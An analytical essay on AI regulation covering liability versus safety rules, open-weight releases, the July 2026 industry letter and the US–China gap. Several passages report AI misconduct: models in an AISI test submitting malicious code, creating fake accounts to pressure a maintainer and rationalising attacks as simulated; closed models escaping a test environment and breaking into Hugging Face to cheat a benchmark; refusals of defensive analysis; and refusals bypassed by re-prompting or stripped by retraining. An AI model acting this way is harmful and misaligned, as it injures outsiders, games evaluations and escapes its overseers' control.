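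McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, would put the burden of proof on regulators, so that innovation is legal unless it is clearly dangerous. There is a real bias in how the public judges regulation, because people notice a harmful product but never see the companies and discoveries that a bad rule prevented. McCune writes that a patchwork of rules held back American aviation in the 1920s and 1930s, until a 1938 law centralised regulation, and that the delay also slowed improvements in safety. This example supports a single national rulebook, but it does not help his case for leaving development alone, because federal officials approve the design of an airliner before passengers can board it.

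The hammer is a poor analogy for similar reasons. A hammer adds little to what an attacker can already do, and it does only what its user chooses. Governments regulate how companies make medicines and explosives because mistakes in making them can hurt many people even when every user behaves well.

### When use-based rules cost more

"Regulating use" can mean punishing misuse afterwards or requiring everyone to follow procedures beforehand. Ball, then a fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, supports punishing misuse but warns that many use-based laws impose procedures. His examples are a 2024 Colorado law and the impact assessments in the EU's AI Act. Both put duties on businesses that use AI for sensitive purposes, even if they don't develop it, so they can apply to far more small companies than a frontier law does. A focus on use therefore benefits startups only if legislators choose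 to punish misuse rather than require procedures.

State AI bills cover everything from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*. A law on deepfakes can target the person who makes one, but if a system causes damage that no user asked for, there may be no such person to prosecute.

Even when there is a criminal, the developer may be better able to prevent the crime. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulated only uses, the police would have to respond to each fraud at taxpayers' expense, while the developer would have little or no obligation to make the frauds harder.

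Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least cost avoider" and generally want that party to be liable. a16z accepts that principle but thinks it often works badly for AI, because developers' precautions would be too broad. Whether they would be too broad depends on the harm. Ordinary users lose almost nothing if a model refuses to help anyone make a pathogen more infectious, but a model would be far less useful if it refused to write any persuasive email in case it was for a scam.

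### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for deciding when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand. They are who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

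Liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each company can choose precautions to suit its own situation. A regulator without that knowledge has to set one standard for everyone. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formalizes the investors' complaint by showing that the best uniform standard suits a company with average risk but is too strict for safer companies and too lenient for more dangerous ones.

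Frontier developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But developers do not yet understand some severe risks either, and Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating those risks. A worrying test result can later help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger, and a court may then add punitive damages. Shavell also considered the case where only the regulator knows about a risk common to all companies. A government that tests several developers' models, or has secret intelligence about weapons programmes, might be in that position. The knowledge condition therefore favours letting developers choose their precautions but requiring them to investigate.

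A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. This limit matters little for most frauds but a great deal for a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, so it favours safety rules for catastrophes. Revenue tests have another weakness here, because the startups they exempt from those rules are also the least able to pay for a disaster. Both the rules and the threat of lawsuits therefore give these startups the weakest incentives to prevent one.

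Shavell also considered whether the party responsible for a harm would escape a lawsuit, as can happen when harms are widely dispersed or hard to trace, like pollution. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model, and tracing is harder still if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. Software has also largely escaped tort liability for the damage it causes, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025). This consideration favours safety rules too.

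Courts can raise damages to partly make up for the harms that companies never pay for. If a company pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, quadruple damages restore its incentive to prevent them, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). But this fails if the company cannot pay even the ordinary damages.

Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is hurt, while regulators and compliance staff cost money every year, which favours liability when harms are rare. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Only a few companies train frontier models, and publishing a safety plan costs them little, so liability is only slightly cheaper than the lightest regulatory duties. It is much cheaper than a permit system, which could delay every release.

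Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on typical accidents, and that governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. In his model, using both is usually better than using either alone. The safety standard sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to do more than it requires, so the standard can be lower than it would have to be without liability. Liability adds nothing only when companies have very little to fear from lawsuits.

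### A precaution that liability would not pay for

An invented example shows how much a company's assets matter. Suppose a $5 million precaution cuts the chance that a model causes $10 billion in damage by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 million in expected damage (0.1 percent of $10 billion), so society should want the developer to take it. The developer's own calculation is different:

saving to the developer = cut in the chance of harm × chance of having to pay × harm or assets, whichever is smaller

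Even if it were certain to have to pay, a developer with $200 million in assets would save only $0.2 million by taking the precaution. It would lose $4.8 million overall, so liability alone would not give it enough reason to act. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $5 billion to lose. If victims had a 50 percent chance of winning, a company that could cover the whole $10 billion would only break even.

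a16z's proposed limits on liability would extend this problem to rich companies. If the law capped damages at $200 million, Google would have no more reason to take the precaution than the startup. The presumption that users are responsible and the time limit on lawsuits would also reduce a developer's chance of having to pay. a16z defends caps and time limits on the ground that they lower insurance costs, especially for small developers. That is a reasonable aim for ordinary lawsuits, but it weakens the claim that liability can replace safety rules for catastrophes.

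The formula assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common rule of negligence, it pays only if it was careless, so a precaution can remove its liability. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

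| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of the harm | Expected damage | Expected payment by the developer, if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, because their cost and the remaining expected damage add up to only $400 million. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures, which cost it $60 million including the expected payment. Under negligence, if courts accepted the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on them and owe nothing. But if courts insisted on the comprehensive measures, the developer would save money by staying with the basic ones and risking bankruptcy.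 Negligence can therefore lead the developer to take more care than strict liability would, but not as much as is best for society.

A disaster could also make a developer more reckless. A company that expects a court judgment to bankrupt it has little left to lose, and Ramakrishnan fears that it might rush to pursue an even riskier model before the judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive.

In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed safety regulation might be premature and that tort law was the best way to govern AI. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous abilities were emerging. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent examiners the power to check.

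### Insurance, disclosure and false alarms

Lawmakers could keep relying on liability by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Suppose that in the invented example the yearly chance of harm is 0.2 percent without the precaution and 0.1 percent with it. The precaution would reduce a fair premium for $10 billion of cover from $20 million to $10 million, so even a small company would save money by spending $5 million on it.

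This works only if the insurer can see which precautions the developer takes. Otherwise precautions don't lower the premium, and a fully insured developer has little reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers would therefore want to inspect laboratories, which brings back the cost of audits. A $10 million premium would also take 5 percent of the small developer's assets every year, far more than any estimate of the cost of a safety plan. Society would still benefit, because the developer would be paying for the risk it creates.

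Insurance also cannot replace liability. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to its suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose. A company that owes victims nothing has nothing to insure, and one whose damages are capped needs cover only up to the cap.

Narrow transparency duties meet the investors' objections better than other safety rules do. Legislators can require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents without knowing which precautions are right, so they are less likely to write the wrong ones into law. Such duties also counteract the incentive not to investigate. a16z itself suggests that developers who promptly report failures of their models to a federal agency should receive legal protection for those reports, which would make honesty less risky.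 But disclosure rules do not compel a developer to take the $5 million precaution, and it could publish a plan that leaves it out.

Stricter rules carry a greater risk of costly false alarms. The precaution in the example is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of harm by at least 0.05 percentage points, and nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened. If the true reduction were 0.01 percentage points, requiring the precaution would make each developer spend $5 million to prevent $1 million in expected damage. Mistakenly delaying the release of a €2 billion model by three months would cost far more, about €50 million at the €17 million a month calculated earlier.

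Ball adds that a powerful central regulator would attract pressure from people with no interest in safety. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies have reason to fear competition from AI and could lobby the regulator to slow AI down. This is a good argument against giving one agency broad power over releases, but a weak one against a duty to disclose.

Ball's own solution is a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise several competing private bodies to examine developers. Developers that met a higher standard of care would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse. They would get more certainty, and no single regulator would control the industry. However, safety would depend heavily on the examiners, because developers would have less of the fear of lawsuits that, in Shavell's model, pushes companies to do more than the minimum.

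### Risks that arise before anyone misuses a model

The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, described the problem in 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless measures, while those that wait for proof may be unprepared when the harm comes. The 2026 edition reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not prove that the danger existed, but the developers had to decide on safeguards before release, when there was no misuse to punish.

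A model can also do something harmful that no user requested. This happened in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

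AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more extreme methods (Cyber Daily). The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

It is better evidence that developers' training had not reliably prevented the behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, without good grounds, that the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem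 was especially marked in Mythos 5.

A use-based law is poorly suited to this incident. The user, AISI, had a lawful purpose and did not ask the agents to attack outsiders. Under a16z's presumption, AISI would still initially be responsible because it had prompted the agents. AISI could have used stronger safeguards and has since tightened its security, so it does bear some responsibility. But only the developers could have changed how they trained the models.

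Prosecutors and courts can also act only on incidents they hear about. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI used several incidents from 2026, including one involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, to argue that similar events could go unreported. They found important limits in Europe's reporting duty and warned that American state laws may also be poorly suited to such events. A government that relied entirely on punishing misuse would still need to require developers to report what their models had done.

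## Why do open-source advocates oppose duties on those who release models?

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot obey some kinds of law, because they no longer control the copies that people download. Open-source advocates fear that duties written with closed models in mind would end the open release of powerful models, even if no legislator intended that. Supporters of oversight see the same loss of control as a reason to impose duties.

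### What an open developer can and cannot do

A developer that keeps its model's weights private trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens questions and answers with separate programs called classifiers, monitors accounts, and bans people who misuse the service. If someone finds a way around these safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness for every user at once. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that most of these safeguards depend on controlling access to the model, so they are lost when the developer publishes the weights. Refusal training remains in downloaded copies, but a user can often remove it with a little more training.

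| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Can comply | Can comply |
| Test before release | Can comply | Can comply, but has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards |
| Report incidents | Finds many in its own records | Knows only what users, victims or researchers tell it |
| Monitor users and ban abusers | Can comply | Can comply only on a service it runs itself |
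| Repair a weakness after release | Can update the model for everyone | Can publish a new version, but the old copies remain |
| Withdraw the model | Can comply | Cannot recall copies on other people's computers |
| Answer for modified versions | Can limit the changes customers make | Cannot foresee or limit the changes |

The duties that are difficult for open-source developers all begin after release. A legislator who wanted to treat open and closed developers alike could therefore put the main duties before release, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly do. By the time SB 1047 reached the governor, even its shutdown clause covered only copies under the developer's control.

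The American laws have also had little effect on open-weight models so far. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, all from the six months to January 2026, each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. That is about a twentieth of the American threshold and half the European one, so none of the four would count as a frontier model in California. Advocates therefore mostly oppose duties that governments might add later. The estimates should also worry supporters of oversight, because a compute threshold can miss models only a few months behind the best.

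### The case for open weights

In June 2026, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, who each write a technology newsletter, made the advocates' case to a general audience in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, which they published themselves after several media outlets turned it down. Lambert and Xu (2026) argued from the history of software that openness serves education, innovation and competition. Students learn to program with free tools, and founders can try an idea without paying for a licence, as Facebook's founders did. Linux, the open-source operating system, ended the dominance of Windows and now runs more than 90 percent of cloud computing. Lambert and Xu see open-weight models as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI, which they call a duopoly.

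The comparison with software supports the argument about competition better than the argument about safety. Programmers can read source code, find the faulty line and correct it, which is why Lambert and Xu quote the saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Nobody can find a fault by reading billions of parameters. The training data are usually unavailable too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

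Open weights are very useful to researchers, who can examine a model's internal activity, retrain parts of it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. AISI needs them for some of its safety research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

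Open models give users privacy and control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers sends no patient data to the developer, and nobody can change or retire the model without the hospital's agreement. Customers of a closed model have no such assurance. Lambert and Xu complain that Anthropic reduced the abilities of its most advanced model when people used it to improve someone else's model.

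Open models are usually cheaper too. AISI compared the cost of two models on hacking exercises that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per exercise at list prices, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. The lower price lets startups put more money into their products, but it is also available to criminals.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives examples that have little to do with startups. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. These projects are strong evidence that open models serve people whom large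 companies neglect, but weaker evidence against frontier laws, because a model that fits on a phone needs far less computing power than any threshold in force.

In September 2026, the Open Source Initiative joined the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University, in asking for more American investment in, and collaboration on, open models. Public money could also ease the conflict over duties by paying for safety tests that a university or a small company could not afford.

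### The July 2026 letter

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American models at a much lower price, and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), this revived efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese open models. Officials who wanted light regulation had blocked several such plans the year before, but some of those officials had since left. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that used distillation to learn from American models. Open-source advocates feared that a crackdown on distillation would also hit open models whose developers had never done it.

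The industry replied on July 24. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter to policymakers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. The signatories never mention China or Moonshot. They argue that open weights:

- let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task
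- create competition among model developers, and also in chips, cloud computing and applications
- free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let them keep their data and whatever improvements they make
- help security, because more people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

The signatories also concede that releasing weights carries "real and distinct risks", because the developer no longer controls them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They consider distillation mostly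 a normal technique and favor narrow legal remedies for its unlawful forms.

This is an argument against prohibition, the heaviest possible duty. The signatories praise rigorous testing and do not object to safety plans or incident reports. They want protections tied to harms already demonstrated, which is Andreessen Horowitz's position on regulation in general and has the same weakness. Nobody can recall an openly released model, so a government that waits for the harm will be too late to do anything about that model.

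The letter's first version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 the same day, including OpenAI, which was not among the original 25. Google had not signed when TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) appeared, but joined over the weekend of July 25 and 26. PPC Land (2026) put the total at 77 a few days later. By August 3, the letter's web page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270.

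OpenAI's signature was unexpected, because Axios had reported two days earlier that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But an OpenAI spokesperson had also told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", and the company had released an open-weight model of its own. Signing was also easy for OpenAI and Google, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

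### Why Anthropic did not sign

In a July 27 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's refusal. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he described those without dangerous abilities as "a public good". He accepted the letter's claims about access and customer control and, with some reservations, its claim about competition. He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese open models. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it would do nothing about terrorists or hostile governments, since they are unlikely to be among the legitimate American businesses it would cover.

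Amodei rejected the signatories' claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought neither was necessarily true, and that the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case.

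He proposed three measures instead of a ban. The first two, tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, target Chinese developers whether or not they publish weights. The third would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, including those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

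Critics were not convinced by Anthropic's statement that it does not support a ban on open-weight models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the company of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused it of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He considers distillation a form of learning, much like training American models on other people's books.

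The most serious allegation came from an unnamed source close to the administration, who told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies had proposed a ban on open-source models. If true, this is the kind of private lobbying that would support a charge of regulatory capture. But the source did not name the laboratories, Amodei has denied that Anthropic did this, and nobody has published any of the proposals. Amodei's public position is also partly against his company's interest, since he opposes the ban that would have helped Anthropic most.

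The administration did not impose a ban that summer. In August it adopted a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release. The framework includes a statement that it does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The letter may have helped, but Sacks and others were already making the same case inside Washington, so it is impossible to isolate the letter's effect.

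### Who gains from open weights?

Most of the 270 signatories are companies, and many of them profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Replit, which sells a programming service built on other developers' models, wants cheaper suppliers, and its president, Michele Catasta, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI instead feared that officials would decide which models a company may offer.

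Meta's signature is harder to explain by the company's own practice. In 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest model. By April 2026 it was offering its new model, Muse Spark, only through a programming interface, according to Epoch AI's data. Had Meta released the weights, Muse Spark would have been the highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch's index at the time. Krikorian wrote in September that "a major US lab" had returned to open weights over the summer but did not name it in his introduction. Meta's signature is therefore poor evidence that the company will publish its strongest models.

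Non-profit signatories such as Mozilla and EleutherAI have less money at stake than the companies that signed with them, and their interests can differ. A restriction that covered only the most powerful models would hardly affect a Māori speech project or a student, but Replit would lose a cheap source of near-frontier ability and Nvidia might lose some customers. Cheap, reliable access to closed models would satisfy many businesses but not researchers, who need the weights. So non-profits have the stronger claim to an exemption for small models and for research, while most of the commercial value is in the large models that safety advocates worry about.

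### A release cannot be undone

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, but it can't take them back once they are public. If testers discover a month after release that a model can help make a nerve agent, a developer that kept the weights private can block those requests or withdraw the model, while one that published them can only issue a warning, which might tell more people what the model can do. This difference matters most when developers and officials are unsure what a model can do, because they could learn more by waiting a few months before release.

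Recent tests show that the remaining safeguards do little. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking exercises, the testers asked again a few times until it complied. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack software or break into a simulated network. The testers did not need to modify either model first.

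Developers might do better by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, since a user can't unlock what the model never learned. A determined user could still teach it that material, but this takes more skill than removing a refusal. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as another promising approach. The problem is harder for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and repairing software flaws will also be good at exploiting them.

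Hardware slows the spread of the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most users would have to rent such a system from a cloud company, which could in principle watch for abuse. This protection is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer match the frontier within a year or less.

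The hardest part of the dispute is whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. An incident in July 2026 gave advocates their best evidence that it helps defenders. OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records, the leading closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous. The company instead used open models on its own computers, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported.

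Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Closed developers could also address the Hugging Face case more narrowly, by giving verified defenders models that refuse fewer requests. But defenders would then depend on a few companies to decide who qualifies, and those companies might decide too late during an attack.

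The balance probably differs by type of harm. In software, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. Nobody can protect people against a new virus as quickly. Delangue's argument is therefore strong for hacking but much weaker for biological weapons.

### What does a release add to existing risks?

Advocates often reply that people can already do harm with search engines, textbooks and other models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to test this claim. They argued that policymakers should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning only the risk its release adds, and set out six steps for estimating it. An analyst names the threat, estimates the risk that already exists without open models, and assesses existing defences against it. The analyst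 then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and his colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. For example, a study might show that a model could describe how to make a pathogen, but not check whether the internet offered the same help. They judged the added risk from automated hacking to be low at the time, but thought open image models had substantially worsened the problem of fake sexual images of real people.

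This method of comparison is still sound, but the conclusion about hacking has to change as models improve. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A search engine cannot do that, so it is no longer a useful baseline.

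The result also depends heavily on what the analyst compares a model with. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The table uses their figures.

| What an unskilled attacker could use otherwise | Average steps completed | What Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | None | 17 steps |
| GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download | 11 | 6 steps |
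| The best American closed models with safeguards off | 28.5 | Nothing |

The last row favours Kimi K3 unfairly, because the public versions of those closed models have their safeguards on. An open model can be well behind the frontier and still be the best hacking tool that a criminal can use without interference. The middle row is the most accurate measure of what this one release changed. But if every developer uses that measure, each can truthfully say that its model adds little to the previous one, while the total added by all the releases keeps growing. A regulator would need to look at both what each release adds and the total.

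These numbers don't measure harm directly. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone gave it a way in.

### How far behind are open models?

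The gap in ability between open and closed models gives society time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
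| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), measure how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The best open model was therefore about three months behind, as it had been a year earlier.

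Mozilla's figure shows what such a lag means in practice. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete half the time. For closed models this length has doubled every 5.5 months, so

task length of closed models ÷ task length of open models = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.7

When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with the length of task they can handle doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. It is unlikely to close that steadily, because closed developers pull ahead again with each new release.

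The evidence on how far open models trail closed ones in hacking is mixed. AISI found a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. But it used closed models from before April 2026, when two new ones made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at the upper end of AISI's range in October. Open models thus seem to trail further in hacking than in general ability, which is somewhat reassuring.

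The risk can still grow even if the gap stays the same. If open models stay four months behind as the frontier advances, they will still reach every dangerous ability four months after closed models do. Four to seven months may be enough for a large company to update its software, but it is probably too short for a small hospital with old computers, and far too short to develop a vaccine.

### What should a mandatory test measure?

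Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing seems neutral between open and closed developers, since both can test a model before release. A similar proposal in *Just Security* would make access to the American market depend on passing tests before release and ongoing tests afterwards. How neutral either proposal would be depends on what counts as a pass.

Suppose a regulator sets a limit on how much a model can help with biological weapons. A closed developer whose model exceeds the limit can add classifiers, show that they work and release the model. An open developer can't comply this way, because users could remove any safeguards it added. The rule would therefore limit how capable open models may be, while closed models could keep improving. Closed developers would gain a lasting advantage at the frontier, as Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts for a standard that only some companies can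 meet. Advocates would have good reason to call this a ban on the strongest open models, even if the law didn't call it one.

The rule may still be justified despite that effect. If users can strip a model's safeguards and use it to make a weapon, open and closed releases carry different risks, and a regulator that treated them alike would be ignoring the evidence. The case for a limit is strong where the harm would be enormous and defence slow, as with engineered viruses. It is weaker for ordinary hacking, where open models also help defenders. A fair approach would be to test an open model with its safeguards removed, compare it with what people can already download, and set a separate limit for each type of harm.

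A regulator could also ask developers to delay a release instead of forbidding it. A developer might offer a powerful model only through its own service for several months, let defenders use it to repair what they can, and then publish the weights. That would turn the present accidental gap into a planned one. Open developers would lose some early users, and the delay would protect very little if developers in other countries published equally capable models without waiting. Amodei accepts the same limit on his own proposal, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part.

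## Would oversight help China overtake the United States?

Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents would slow a large American developer by a few hours or days a year. The best Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to eight months, so such light rules are very unlikely to determine whether China overtakes the United States. But if a government held back every new model for three months, the delay could erase much of that lead, which makes the China argument a serious objection to requiring permission before release. The evidence from 2026 better supports a second version of the argument, which concerns open-weight models.

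### The argument and who makes it

Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it. In July 2024, he and Horowitz described on a podcast a dinner they had just had with Donald Trump. Horowitz said Trump called AI "very scary" but said "we absolutely have to win", because a world in which China won would be very bad (quoted in Masnick, 2026, *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*).

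Horowitz thought this was closer to the truth than the Biden White House's more complicated view. He wanted to regulate problems once they appeared, and he compared acting earlier to banning cars because someone might one day build one that went 500 miles an hour. Andreessen said they had also discussed the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

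Wanting to win does not rule out any particular safety rule. To get from one to the other, an opponent of oversight has to show four things:

- the rule delays American developers by enough to matter
- Chinese developers do not lose as much time
- the American lead makes people safer
- the harm that the rule prevents is smaller than the harm from losing part of the lead.

### How large is the American lead?

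According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index of general ability since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The US government's testers at CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier.

The gap looked smaller by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Raschka's figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in December was only three months, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) noted that the model was still 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on a separate index.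 In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) said the gap could grow to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Some widely quoted figures make the two countries look almost level, but a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability because many public tests have become too easy for the best models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the countries' top models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9. On PortBench, which measures how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2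 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train on it.

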